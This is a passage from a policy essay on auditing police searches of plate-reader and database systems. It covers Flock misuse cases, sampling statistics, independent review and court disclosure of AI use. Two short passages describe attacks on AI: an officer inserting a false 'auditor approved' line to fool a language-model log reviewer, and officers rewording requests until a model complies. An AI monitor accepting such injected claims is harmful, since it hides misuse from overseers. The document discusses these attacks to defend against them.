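The auditors also reviewed each agency's internal affairs files from January 2016 onwards and found no case of plate-reader misuse. They did not find this reassuring, because an agency that never checks its searches is unlikely to find any misuse. Fresno completed its first audit in June 2021, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 14 Responses*.

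The Associated Press' 2016 investigation *Across US, Police Officers Abuse Confidential Databases* counts officers nationwide who were caught misusing criminal history and driver databases. Reporters requested disciplinary records from all 50 states and about three dozen of the largest police departments. Between 2013 and 2015, agencies fired or suspended officers and other employees for misuse, or accepted their resignations, more than 325 times. They gave reprimands, counselling or other minor discipline in more than 250 cases, and in over 90 more the records didn't specify the discipline.

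These figures don't give a rate of misuse. Some departments produced no records, and some states said they didn't track the problem fully. On the other hand, the count includes a few trivial cases, such as officers who looked up their own car registration, and may include some people twice. Even so, the reporters were surely right that the true number was much higher.

Audits uncovered some of the cases. Others emerged during investigations into different misconduct, or because the person looked up grew suspicious and complained. Carol Gibbs, who ran a database for the Illinois State Police, told the reporters that if officers at an agency made 10,000 queries in a month, she couldn't tell which were improper unless someone complained. But most people never find out that an officer has looked them up.

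### Checking only the heaviest users

A review can also miss misuse if it checks only the heaviest users. Minnesota's Department of Public Safety reviewed searches of its driver's licence database each month, but only those by the 50 heaviest users. An employee of the state's natural resources department made nearly 19,000 queries over five years without appearing among them, according to Techdirt's *State Audit Finds More Than Half Of Minnesota's 11,000 Law Enforcement Users* (2013). MPR News' *Auditor* (2013) reported that about 90% of his searches were for women and that he made thousands of searches off duty.

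He made about 3,800 searches a year on average. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Law Enforcement’s Use of State Databases* (2013) counted more than 11,000 police users of the same website, who made about 3.8 million queries in a year, or roughly 345 each. He was searching about eleven times as often as the average user, and the review still missed him. A check for off-duty searches, or for users who searched almost entirely for women, would probably have caught him much sooner.

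The Minnesota auditors tried checks like these on every user of the website. More than half had searched for people with their own name or surname, or had searched disproportionately for one sex, but state records showed that 88 police employees had misused the website that year.

Techdirt overstated the finding in its headline, which claimed that more than half had "misused" the data. The auditors hadn't investigated the searches they flagged, and the evaluation manager told legislators that the exercise showed only that the problem might be widespread. An officer named Anderson in Minnesota will look up many unrelated people with the same surname. A check that flags half the workforce can justify further work, but reviewers can't use it to decide whom to investigate.

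In an April 2014 update, the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor reported that the state had begun random audits and acquired a tool to detect unusual patterns. The tool still needed rules to separate possible misuse from ordinary work. The state later disclosed only a handful of employees disciplined for database misuse between 2013 and 2015, according to the Austin Daily Herald's *Minn. audit finds half of cops did questionable searches* (2016). The new checks may have deterred officers, or the state may have found or disclosed very little misuse.

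### Immigration searches in Flock's logs

Flock Safety has more than 120,000 plate-reading cameras around the United States, according to *Flock tightens guardrails* (Capelouto, 2026). Police can search other agencies' cameras, and each search appears in the logs of the agencies whose cameras it covered. One town's log can therefore show what officers across the country have searched for.

Activists used a public records request to get such a log from the police in Danville, Illinois. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that the log contained more than 4,000 searches that state and local police had run for federal authorities or with a possible immigration focus. The immigration agency ICE had no contract with Flock, but it could ask a local officer to search on its behalf, sometimes as an informal favour.

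The evidence came from the reason field, which Flock requires users to fill in. Officers had typed "immigration", "ICE" and "ICE+ERO" (ERO is the branch of ICE that arrests and deports people). Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock Safety’s license plate readers used for immigration enforcement* (2025) describes how reporters filtered the field for such words to find local cases. Matching whole words avoids false hits in this kind of search, since "police" and "office" both contain "ice".

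The Barbed Wire's *Texas Police Are Running Constitutionally Questionable AI License Plate Searches for ICE* counted 307 immigration searches by Texas agencies in the same log. It pointed out that the log omitted any search that didn't include Danville's cameras.

According to 404 Media's *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network*, a Texas officer searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had given herself an abortion. 404 Media also reported that a California department ran a search in connection with an "immigration protest". Logs from three police departments then showed that Customs and Border Protection, the federal border agency, regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras itself. One of those departments hadn't known that it was sharing data with the agency, 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* reported. Flock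 said it had paused its federal pilot schemes.

The departments whose officers typed "immigration" could have read those log entries at any time. Perhaps some did and saw nothing wrong, but only outsiders asked whether the public had agreed to the practice. An internal reviewer who looks only for rule violations will miss a practice that the whole department accepts.

Police kept running searches for ICE after the publicity. Florida's wildlife police ran dozens, according to 404 Media. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *S.T.O.P., LatinoJustice PRLDEF Report Finds NY Police Search Flock for ICE* (August 2026) named four places in New York state where police had run explicit ICE searches, and described search patterns at other agencies that suggested more. Officers who know that reporters read the reason field may start giving vaguer reasons, so a keyword search probably works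 best the first time.

### Officers who tracked partners and exes

On 2 August 2026, the Washington Post reported that at least 50 officers had faced charges or accusations of misusing Flock and similar systems. *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (Harwell, MacMillan and Schaffer, 2026) begins with a Georgia woman whose former boyfriend, a small-town police chief, always seemed to know where she was. She put up cameras at home and had mechanics search her car for trackers. Eventually he texted her that he was using Flock.

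Many departments did little to oversee their officers' searches, and Flock let the departments decide whether to turn on settings that might have deterred misuse, according to the version of the investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The Post used public information to work out that one Indianapolis officer had apparently searched 3,759 times in ten months for vehicles used by his wife and two acquaintances. The city's police did not regularly audit searches of Flock license plate readers. They suspended one officer, audited the whole system and found more cases. On 23 September, prosecutors charged five officers, whose conduct the police chief said had "crossed into criminal" territory (Parks, 2026, *Five Indianapolis police officers accused of abusing Flock license plate readers*).

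By then the Post's national count had reached at least 100 police employees, according to Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026), which quotes the newspaper at length. Some of that increase came from departments that had only just started looking for misuse.

Most of these cases are still accusations, but at least one has ended in a conviction. A former officer in Costa Mesa, California, pleaded guilty in April to using Flock and police databases to monitor his wife, a mistress and several romantic rivals, according to Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. In December, *When the Watchers Get Watched* (2026), by DeFlock The USA, a group that campaigns against the cameras, reported charges against two officers in southern Illinois.

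The number of alleged searches varies widely. *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that an officer allegedly searched for his former girlfriend more than 2,000 times. *An Ohio police lieutenant allegedly used Flock cameras 29 times* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a lieutenant in Sharonville, Ohio, faces a felony charge over 29 searches, which his department found in an audit. Any competent review should notice 2,000 searches for one person, but a reviewer could easily mistake 29 for ordinary work.

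An Indianapolis officer allegedly searched for his ex-wife's number plate more than 1,000 times. He told investigators that he had used a colleague's login, which was still open on his laptop after a training exercise. A reviewer who relied on the name in the log would have suspected the colleague.

### What the reason field can and can't do

A reason field helps only if officers enter something a reviewer can check. In Sacramento, the California auditors found that users left both the reason and the case number blank in 66% of searches. Los Angeles required a case number, but some users typed "investigation" instead. A September 2026 headline on Slashdot listed "LMAO", "IDK", "Hehe" and "Asdfg" among the reasons officers gave for Flock searches.

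A case number is better than a free-text reason because the software can reject a number that doesn't exist. But an officer who wants to find his ex-wife can enter the case number of a burglary he is working on, so someone has to open the case file and check whether she has any connection to the burglary.

With a less-restricted model, the reviewer has much more information to check, provided that the log keeps the prompt and the agent's tool calls. If an officer gives "burglary" as the reason but asks the model where a woman has parked overnight since March, the mismatch is obvious. However, an officer can word the prompt to hide misuse, just as they can with the reason.

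### Changes by Flock and the states

Flock announced new safeguards on 13 August 2026, less than two weeks after the Post's investigation. By the end of the year, every police customer must use its Audit Assistance tool, which flags unusual searches. Fortune (2026) reported that the system locks out a flagged user until the agency has reviewed the activity. According to The Record, officers must also enter a case number, which had been optional since July 2025, but they can bypass this in emergencies. Flock says it will automatically flag each bypass for review.

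The company also cut the standard retention period for camera data from 30 days to seven, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). This limits how far back an officer can trace someone's movements.

Flock's audit tool compares each user's searches with the agency's normal use, according to *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026). About a third of Flock's customers had switched it on before it became compulsory, WKBW reported. In Georgia, it seems to have found misuse that nobody had noticed. Savannah fired six police employees after an investigation that began with the tool's flags. Audits also led DeKalb County to suspend eight people, and led to the arrest of a dispatch supervisor in Conyers over more than 30 searches.

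Savannah's mayor said that "the safeguards worked". They did find the six employees, and most cities couldn't have said the same a year earlier. Flock has also said that its permanent logs help agencies investigate misuse and that misuse is rare, but it can't know that misuse is rare if most of its customers haven't been looking for it.

The ACLU objects that no independent party has evaluated the tool and that Flock's only evidence is that agencies identified more misuse after it was introduced. The criticism is fair, because agencies that had never read their logs would have found more misuse with almost any method. To judge the tool, an outsider would need to know how many flags it raised, how many proved to be misuse and how many cases it missed.

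Comparing officers with others in their own agency can also miss widespread misuse, because if half of a department runs searches as favours for ICE, those searches may not stand out. The department's own administrator reviews the flags, which wouldn't have helped the woman in Georgia, whose former boyfriend ran the department.

State governments have taken different approaches. Illinois ordered an end to the border agency's access in August 2025 after a state audit, according to *Documented Misuse*, a timeline on the anonymous campaign site FuckFlock. In Washington, a court ruled that plate-reader data was open to public records requests, and a new law then exempted it, according to a local newspaper summarised in *Articles & Evidence* on StopFlock, another campaign site. The exemption protects drivers, since otherwise anyone could ask where a neighbour's car had been. But if it also covers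 the search logs, it blocks the records requests that revealed most of the immigration searches. A legislature could exempt the drivers' data and still require police to release officers' search records with the number plates removed.

### How many records to read

Reading every record is impossible for a busy force, so a reviewer has to take a sample. Suppose that a proportion p of all records are misuse. One record picked at random is innocent with probability 1 − p, and n records are all innocent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample includes at least one misuse is therefore:

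1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of including at least one record of misuse, a random sample needs at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) records, where p is the share of records that show misuse. If one record in a thousand shows misuse, that is 2,995 records. Reading them at five minutes each takes about 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work.

That calculation holds only if the reviewer can recognise all misuse from the record alone. An officer's search for his ex-wife, filed under a real burglary case, looks like any other burglary search. If the reviewer recognises only a quarter of the misuse, the rate of recognisable misuse is p/4, and the sample has to be about four times as large.

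| Share of records that are misuse | Records to read if the reviewer recognises all misuse | Hours | Records to read if the reviewer recognises a quarter | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 25 | 1,197 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 | 11,982 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,496 | 119,828 | 9,986 |

A force can reduce the work of review by making misuse easier to recognise. After its own scandals, Miami-Dade's police department began quarterly audits in which it picks officers at random and asks them to explain their searches. Reviewers can compare the explanations with the case files. Asking would also have exposed the borrowed login in Indianapolis, because the colleague whose login was used would have said he never made those searches.

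The chance of getting caught is what matters to an officer. Suppose a force makes 100,000 queries a year and samples 2,995, about 3%. An officer who makes 29 improper searches, as the Ohio lieutenant allegedly did, has about a 59% chance of having at least one sampled. If the reviewer recognises only a quarter of the improper searches in the sample, the chance of getting caught falls to about 20%. An officer who makes 3,759 improper searches is almost certain to have some sampled, and the reviewer would very probably recognise at least one.

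Sampling users often makes more sense than sampling individual records, because misuse tends to cluster. Forty searches in a row for one woman's number plate look suspicious in a way that a single search doesn't. If a reviewer picks a tenth of all users at random each month and reads each one's searches together, each user has a 72% chance of being picked at least once in a year. The reviewer can sort the searches by target and skim them, so this needn't take five minutes per record.

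Because AI agents make many tool calls, it is better to sample whole tasks and allow more time for each. Reviewing 2,995 tasks at 20 minutes each would take almost 1,000 hours.

### How many flags are real

Software can check every record, which no human reviewer can do. But because misuse is rare, even a good flag mostly marks legitimate searches. If 100 of 100,000 queries are misuse, a flag that catches 80% of misuse and wrongly marks 2% of legitimate searches will mark 80 misuses and 1,998 legitimate searches.

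| | Misuse | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,998 | 2,078 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 97,902 | 97,922 |
| All queries | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 2,078 flags, or about one in 26, point to real misuse. A supervisor who clears the first twenty will be tempted to clear the rest without checking them. Discipline based on the flag alone would be wrong 96% of the time. Locking users out automatically has a similar problem, though Flock's tool looks at a user's behaviour over time and may well raise fewer false alarms.

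The flag is still well worth having, because the 2,078 records it selects include 80 misuses, while a reviewer would expect about two among 2,078 records picked at random.

Reducing false alarms helps the reviewer more than catching extra misuse does. If flagging caught 95% of misuse with the same number of false alarms, about one flag in 22 would be correct. If it still caught 80% but wrongly marked only 0.2% of legitimate searches, the total would fall to 280 flags, and more than one in four would be correct. In practice, stricter flagging usually also misses more misuse.

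The 20 unflagged misuses are harder to catch. A reviewer who reads only flagged entries will never see them, and officers may learn what triggers a flag.

### Combining random samples with targeted checks

Random samples and targeted checks make up for each other's weaknesses. A random sample can turn up kinds of misuse that nobody thought to look for, and it gives an estimate of how common misuse is. Targeted checks find more cases per hour of review. The California auditors recommended an audit plan that covered both sampling and areas of particular risk.

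These checks are based on past cases, and each has an innocent explanation that the reviewer should rule out first.

| Check | Past case | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated searches for one person | 3,759 searches in Indianapolis | A long surveillance operation |
| Searches for ex-partners or relatives | The guilty plea in Costa Mesa | A common surname |
| Searches for colleagues | A Florida trooper said dozens of officers looked her up after she stopped one for speeding | An internal investigation |
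| Searches for public figures or journalists | Two Miami-Dade officers ran checks on a journalist who had criticised the department | A threat against that person |
| Searches at odd hours or off duty | The Minnesota employee's 19,000 queries | Overtime, or an urgent call |
| Use of an account by someone who has left | A Georgia investigator accused of using his old employer's Flock access more than 60 times in three weeks | A secondment |
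| Emergency bypasses, and blank or meaningless reasons | Sacramento's blank fields | A real emergency, or haste |

Less-restricted models call for one more check, on officers who keep rewording a request after the model refuses it.

Searches for ex-partners are the hardest to detect, because a police force doesn't usually have a list of whom its officers have dated, and compiling one would be intrusive. The software can check searches against records the force already holds, such as emergency contacts and home addresses, and otherwise look for repeated searches with no matching case. Blocking such searches in advance wouldn't work. Peggy Bell, who ran Delaware's criminal justice database, told the Associated Press that no system could stop an officer from looking up his ex-wife's new boyfriend, because the boyfriend might have real dealings with the police.

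Suppose the force with 100,000 queries has 250 hours a year for review. It could use half to check 1,500 random records and half to check 500 flags, at 15 minutes a flag. The random sample has a 78% chance of including at least one case of misuse, although the reviewer may not recognise it. The 500 flags should include about 19 cases even if the reviewer chooses them at random from all the flags, and more if the software ranks them well. If the force used all 250 hours on random records, they would include only about three cases.

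If the reviewer finds no misuse in the 1,500 random records, the force can be 95% confident that recognisable misuse occurs in less than about 0.2% of queries, which could still mean nearly 200 cases in 100,000 queries.

### Using AI to review the logs

No police force could afford to have people read every prompt in the log, but a language model could check each one against the case file and flag mismatches that a simple rule would miss. For example, it might flag a detective on a fraud case who keeps asking about a witness's social life.

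The results in Georgia are the best evidence in favour, but they are indirect. Flock's tool flags unusual search patterns, which is easier than judging whether a prompt fits a case. It is also unclear how much misuse the tool misses. Minnesota's pattern tool needed rules from people who knew police work before it could separate misuse from routine use.

Using a language model to review the logs has several risks. An officer could add a line to a prompt saying that an auditor had already approved the search, and the reviewing model might treat that as true. The model might also miss the same kinds of misuse as the model it is checking, especially if both come from the same developer. A tired human reviewer may accept the model's explanations without opening the file. And if the model wrongly clears a record, nobody is likely to look at it again.

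The force can partly measure how well the model detects misuse before relying on it. Its independent reviewer could plant 50 invented cases of misuse in a copy of the log, using dummy accounts so that no real officer comes under suspicion. If the model catches 40, its true catch rate for misuse of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%. The reviewer should base some cases on real ones and make others unlike any known case, because a model that catches only obvious misuse is no better than a rule that counts repeated searches.

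For now, the model should be able to flag additional records for human review but never remove any from the random sample. A person should read the original record and decide whether the search was misuse. Experts whom Stateline interviewed wanted regular independent audits of police AI tools, and an AI log reviewer is one of those tools.

### Who should review the logs

The Minnesota auditors thought that police chiefs were best placed to spot misuse because they know their officers' shifts and duties. An outsider can't easily tell, for example, that a detective was on leave on the day of a search. But the chief may be the person misusing the system, as in Georgia, or may prefer not to find a scandal. In Fresno and Marin, the people who began checking searches after California's audit started also used the system, which the California auditors called a conflict of interest.

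It is better for an independent reviewer to choose which searches a supervisor needs to explain, and to judge the explanations. Justice Department lawyers do a version of this when they check the FBI's searches under Section 702, although the FBI belongs to the same department.

To be independent in practice, the reviewer needs:

- **Control of the sample.** If the force picks the records, it can leave out the awkward ones.
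- **Direct access to the original logs and case files.** A summary from the force, or from its software supplier, isn't enough.
- **No account for running searches.** The reviewer can read records but not create them, and someone else checks what the reviewer has opened.
- **A secure post and budget.** The chief can't dismiss the reviewer or cut the money after a bad report.
- **The right to go over the chief's head.** The reviewer can take a finding straight to a prosecutor or the elected body.
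- **A mandate that covers policy as well as misconduct.** The reviewer should report practices that the public may never have agreed to, such as searches for ICE, even if every officer followed the department's rules.

Ryan Mears, the Indianapolis prosecutor, said that many of the proposed safeguards would not have stopped the officers he charged. He asked whether the system needed independent or even judicial oversight. He also said that the Post had initiated much of the case, so the newspaper had in effect done the reviewer's job.

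Forces can share the expense of reviewing logs. If eight small forces each need 250 hours of review a year, they would need one full-time reviewer between them, and a county or state auditor could employ that person. A force that can't pay its share of the salary should not have a less-restricted model.

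## Disclosing AI use to courts, defendants and the public

An independent reviewer usually reads a log weeks or months after the search, which is too late for a judge deciding on a warrant. A defendant needs details of his own case rather than a general finding about the force. Most other people will never see a log and can judge the programme only by what the force publishes.

| Audience | What they need to know | When | What can stay secret |
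|---|---|---|---|
| A judge asked for a warrant | That a model produced the lead, what it searched and how officers checked the result | Before signing | Nothing that bears on the decision, though the judge can seal the papers |
| A defendant | The prompt, the whole output, the model and its settings, and what officers did next | Early enough to test it, and before any guilty plea | Informants' names, and technical details that a judge agrees to protect |
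| The public | How often police use the model, on how many people, with what results and how much misuse | Every year | Anything that would expose a live case |

### Telling the judge where a lead came from

In Cleveland, Ohio, police investigating the murder of Blake Story used Clearview's face search, which returned several possible matches, including Qeyeon Tolbert. Police got a warrant for his home and found a gun they said was the murder weapon, but their sworn statement to the judge did not mention face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*.

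In January 2025 Judge Richard McMonagle threw out the evidence from the search. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reported that he compared the Clearview match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which isn't enough by itself to justify a warrant. Prosecutors appealed. The ACLU of Ohio supported the ruling and argued that police must also tell judges why facial recognition searches go wrong, including operator mistakes and false-match rates that differ by race.

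Language model output can also be treated like a tip, which police may follow up as long as they check it and tell the judge that it is a tip. If a model names a suspect, the officer should check the name and tell the judge that it came from a model. If the model only points to a record that the officer then reads, the officer can swear to what the record says and explain how he found it.

In the invented warehouse fire, an officer could explain the use of AI in four sentences: "An AI model searched the vehicle register for white vans matching part of a number plate. It listed 40. I compared them with camera footage and saw this one near the site at 2.10 a.m. The model can miss vehicles, and I have not checked the rest of the register." A force could put a version of this on its standard application form, so that officers would have to choose to leave it out.

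### The duty to disclose evidence that helps the defence

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must give the defence favourable evidence that matters to guilt or punishment. Later rulings extended this to evidence that undermines a prosecution witness and evidence that only the police know about. A prosecutor therefore can't excuse a failure to disclose such evidence by saying that the detective never mentioned using an AI model.

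Similarly, prosecutors in England and Wales must disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or assist the accused. Investigators must keep relevant material and tell the prosecutor about it.

Disclosure is difficult when a model finds the lead but prosecutors don't use its output as evidence. Suppose one of the 40 van owners goes on trial, and the evidence against him is a petrol receipt and a witness. Prosecutors could say the model is irrelevant because the jury will never hear about it, but the list contains 39 other people who might have done it, and the prompt might show that the detective asked only about people he already disliked. If the witness picked out the owner after police showed her his photo, the defence also needs to know why police chose that photo.

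Disclosure can also protect a good prosecution. Calder and colleagues point out that a detail invented by a model could make a weak case look strong enough to charge, but could also wreck a strong one if the defence finds it and the witness then seems unreliable. Prosecutors would much rather discover the error before trial.

The timing of disclosure matters because many defendants plead guilty and never have a trial. It also matters in the magistrates' courts, where over 90% of criminal cases in England and Wales finish without a jury. Magistrates who rule an AI-drafted statement inadmissible have usually read it, and must then disregard it when deciding guilt.

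### Court rulings on face recognition searches

The most useful ruling so far is *State v. Tybear Miles*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided unanimously on 24 June 2026. It concerns a fatal 2021 shooting in Jersey City. A confidential informant who hadn't seen the shooting watched footage recorded two blocks away and gave police a man's nickname and Instagram username. An officer ran the Instagram photo through a face recognition system and recorded "a positive match" with Tybear Miles. Miles's sister and a former girlfriend later recognised him in other footage, but nobody identified him as the gunman and no camera had filmed the shooting.

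The prosecution eventually handed over four pages showing two searches. One returned ten possible matches and ranked Miles eighth. In the other, his pictures took the top five places. The state police said they had no record of any request in the case, and the public defender's office said it was "very unclear" where the results had come from. A log with an entry number and a user's name would have shown their source.

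Prosecutors called face recognition only an "investigatory tool" that they wouldn't use at trial, and said the informant would have led them to Miles anyway. The state's association of police chiefs, NJSACOP (2025), agreed that the software had played only a minimal role. The attorney general opposed disclosing how the software worked but conceded disclosure of basic information, such as which image police had used and which matches they got.

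The court ordered the prosecution to identify the tools and explain how police had used them. This information could help Miles question the identifications, criticise the investigation or suggest that someone else was guilty. The court said that in most cases this disclosure will be the minimum a fair trial requires.

Miles did not get the software's source code. Under New Jersey law, if the prosecution shows good cause to protect a trade secret, the defendant has to show a particular need for it. Miles admitted he didn't yet know whether he needed the code, so the court left the question for later. In *Arteaga*, a 2023 robbery case, a lower appeal court had ordered the prosecution to hand over all 13 items on the defence's list, including source code, after hearing from the defence's expert. NACDL's *New Jersey v. Arteaga Appellate Decision* describes that decision as the first appellate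 ruling to apply the *Brady* duty to this kind of information. The Supreme Court has now told trial judges not to treat those 13 items as a checklist.

*Miles* rests partly on New Jersey's broad disclosure rules, so courts elsewhere may not follow it. In an older Florida case, an appeal court upheld a man's conviction for selling crack cocaine and ruled that he had no right to see the other matches, according to Biometric Update's *Florida legislators schooled in biometrics as appeal court rejects other matches*. The New Jersey approach is better because a defendant can't argue that another match looks more like the culprit until he has seen it.

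Late disclosure can also lead a court to reverse a conviction. EDRM's *Criminal Conviction Reversed* recounts that Maryland prosecutors told a robbery defendant named Johnson about a face recognition search only about a week before his trial in February 2024. They didn't name the software or say whether it had produced other leads. The trial judge offered to postpone the case, which would have been a poor remedy for a man in jail awaiting trial. An appeals court later reversed the conviction, according to the Public Justice Center, which had filed a brief in the case.

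In a New York harassment case, police identified the defendant through face recognition run by the fire department, bypassing the police department's own approved methods. The investigation also involved unlawful access to driver records and an altered photo in a line-up. The court dismissed the case, according to internetcases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case*.

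### Applying the rulings to generative AI

The leading rulings concern face recognition, so lawyers have to apply them to language models by analogy. In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge hearing a case about immigration agents' use of force in Chicago, described body camera footage of an agent giving ChatGPT a brief sentence and some images and asking it to write a report. She said in a footnote that this undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports didn't match the footage. She was assessing whether to believe the agents, not whether they had to disclose their use of AI, and she knew about ChatGPT only because a camera had recorded it.

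*Miles* can be applied fairly easily to AI models. The tools are the model, its version and the safeguards in force. The prompts, outputs, tool calls and the officer's next step show how police used them. If an officer reworded a request several times before the model complied, the defence should see every attempt. It should also see the model's first draft of any statement. Police in California already have to keep such drafts for official reports.

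Source code would probably help a defendant less with a language model than with face recognition, because the code explains little about why the model gave a particular answer. Rerunning the prompt on the same version of the model would be more useful. A developer could let a defence expert do this under a judge's order without handing over the model. Answers can vary between runs, so the expert should repeat the prompt many times and report how often the important detail appears.

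British prosecutors may already be dealing with this problem on a larger scale. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* reported that Derbyshire police had taken an officer off frontline duties during an investigation into alleged AI-generated evidence. PCWPlus' *AI-jal készülhettek rendőrségi bizonyítékok Nagy-Britanniában*, a Hungarian report based on The Sunday Times, said the Crown Prosecution Service was contacting defence lawyers and courts about cases that might be affected. In October, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* described a misconduct investigation into a senior Derbyshire detective, who may be the same officer. None of the allegations has been proven.

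A complete log would let prosecutors list the affected cases in an afternoon. Without one, they may have to reread every case the officer worked on, including those that ended in conviction. The same month, police forces in England and Wales were told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements, as Thorne reported in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026).

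### Hiding the first evidence trail

Police sometimes hide how they found a suspect by building a second, more ordinary explanation for the same evidence. American lawyers call this parallel construction. Reuters revealed in 2013 that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration had been passing on tips from intelligence intercepts, wiretaps and informants, and telling agents to leave its role out of their reports and testimony. In one example, agents learned that a certain vehicle would be at a certain truck stop. They asked local police to find an excuse to pull it over, and a drug dog then searched it, so the case appeared in court to have started with a traffic stop.

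Officials defended the practice as a lawful and long-standing way to protect sources. Building the second trail was reasonable, since police should look for independent evidence when they get a tip, but concealing the tip was wrong. If the original search was illegal, a defendant may be able to have the later evidence excluded, but he can't ask for that if he doesn't know about the search. The FBI's secrecy agreements for cell-site simulators had much the same effect.

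AI models make it easier to hide how police came to suspect someone. An agent could compare thousands of people's posts, location records and vehicle registrations, then give a detective one name. The detective could ask a patrol officer to watch that person until he broke a traffic law. Every statement in the police report might be true, but the defence would have no reason to ask about the thousands of other people whose data the agent had compared.

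A police force can reduce the risk of nondisclosure by forbidding officers to omit a model's role from reports, warrant applications or testimony, and by automatically sending the prosecutor the log reference whenever a case leads to a charge. The prosecutor can still ask a judge to protect an informant or a sensitive method. An independent reviewer should also check a sample of charges, especially those that began with an apparently random traffic stop, to see whether anyone had queried a model about the defendant beforehand.

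### The football match that Copilot invented

In October 2025 a safety group run by Birmingham City Council decided, on the recommendation of West Midlands Police, that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. The force had used Microsoft Copilot in its research. Copilot is an ordinary commercial assistant, so the case is not evidence about models with loosened safeguards, but it shows how badly a force can answer a simple question about whether it used AI.

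| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2025 | The force gives the safety group a report citing Maccabi's match against West Ham in November 2023, which never took place |
| 1 December | Chief Constable Craig Guildford tells MPs that the error came from "social media scraping" and denies that it came from AI |
| 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells MPs that the force does not use AI and that the error came from a Google search |
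| 12 January | Guildford writes to MPs that it came from Copilot |
| 14 January | The chief inspector of constabulary publishes his preliminary findings |

The chief inspector's *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) listed eight inaccuracies in the October report. A member of the force had told Cooke's team that the invented match was "an AI hallucination". Some of the material hadn't gone through the force's intelligence unit, so nobody there had validated it. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had led the force to overstate the threat from Maccabi's fans, but found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part.

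The invented match did not cause the ban. The group decided on 16 October, eight days before it received the report, although it then used the report to reconsider. However, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that AI had contributed more than one false claim. A letter the force sent the group on 10 October, before the decision, also contained questionable information about disorder in Amsterdam, some of it from an AI search.

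The committee concluded that Guildford had not misled it on purpose. Nobody had authorised the use of Copilot, and staff did not tell him about it at first. But others in the force knew about it by 6 January, and MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

On 14 January the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said that she had lost confidence in Guildford. The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026) reported that this was the first such declaration in two decades. Guildford stepped down that month and received £57,800, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026).

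In August the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct. The IOPC alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Two other senior officers are under investigation for possible misconduct. The investigations will not necessarily lead to disciplinary hearings.

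### What a usage record would have settled

A log of Copilot searches would have recorded who searched for Maccabi's earlier matches, when, the wording they used and Copilot's output. It would also have distinguished the AI's errors from the officers'. For example, the October report said 5,000 Dutch police were deployed in Amsterdam. Guildford later called this a "professional assumption", while Dutch commanders told Cooke's team that the true figure was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Human misunderstanding seems more likely there, but without a record of the searches, outsiders can't be sure which of the other claims came from Copilot.

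Guildford, the force's chief, could have checked such a log before he gave evidence in December and avoided having to correct himself twice, though the force would still have looked careless.

The log wouldn't have settled everything. An officer who spoke to the Dutch police by video threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email, and nobody had recorded the call. The log also wouldn't have shown why senior officers believed the worst about Maccabi's fans. And because the AI use was unauthorised, it might not have appeared in the force's log at all, which is another reason to block unapproved AI services on police devices.

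The force had also been warned only weeks earlier, when an ethics panel questioned whether it should use AI at all, according to The JC's *West Midlands Police used false information created by AI*. The force could easily have responded by labelling each AI-derived sentence in the report and linking it to the original source. Anyone looking for that link would have found that the West Ham match had no source.

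### What the public can see now

Court disclosure helps only people whom police charge. The other 39 van owners would never learn that a model had listed them. The privacy group EPIC welcomed *Miles*, but *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, by EPIC clerk Lesley (2026), has the subtitle "What About the Rest of Us?"

Existing public records answer that question in very different ways.

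| | US wiretap report | US federal AI inventories | EU register of high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Court orders | AI use cases | AI systems |
| Detail | Offences, length, people overheard, cost, arrests and convictions | A description of each use case | A reduced set of details for police systems |
| Who can read it | Anyone | Anyone | For police systems, only the European Commission and certain national authorities |
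| Main gap | Surveillance that needs no wiretap order | Uses that an agency leaves out as sensitive, and how often staff use the rest | The public sees none of the police entries |

The annual wiretap report is the best template for disclosing AI use to the public. Judges and prosecutors must both submit figures, so what one omits can still appear in the other's submission. Arrests and convictions often come years after a wiretap, so later reports add them. A similar report on AI agents would have to count people instead of orders.

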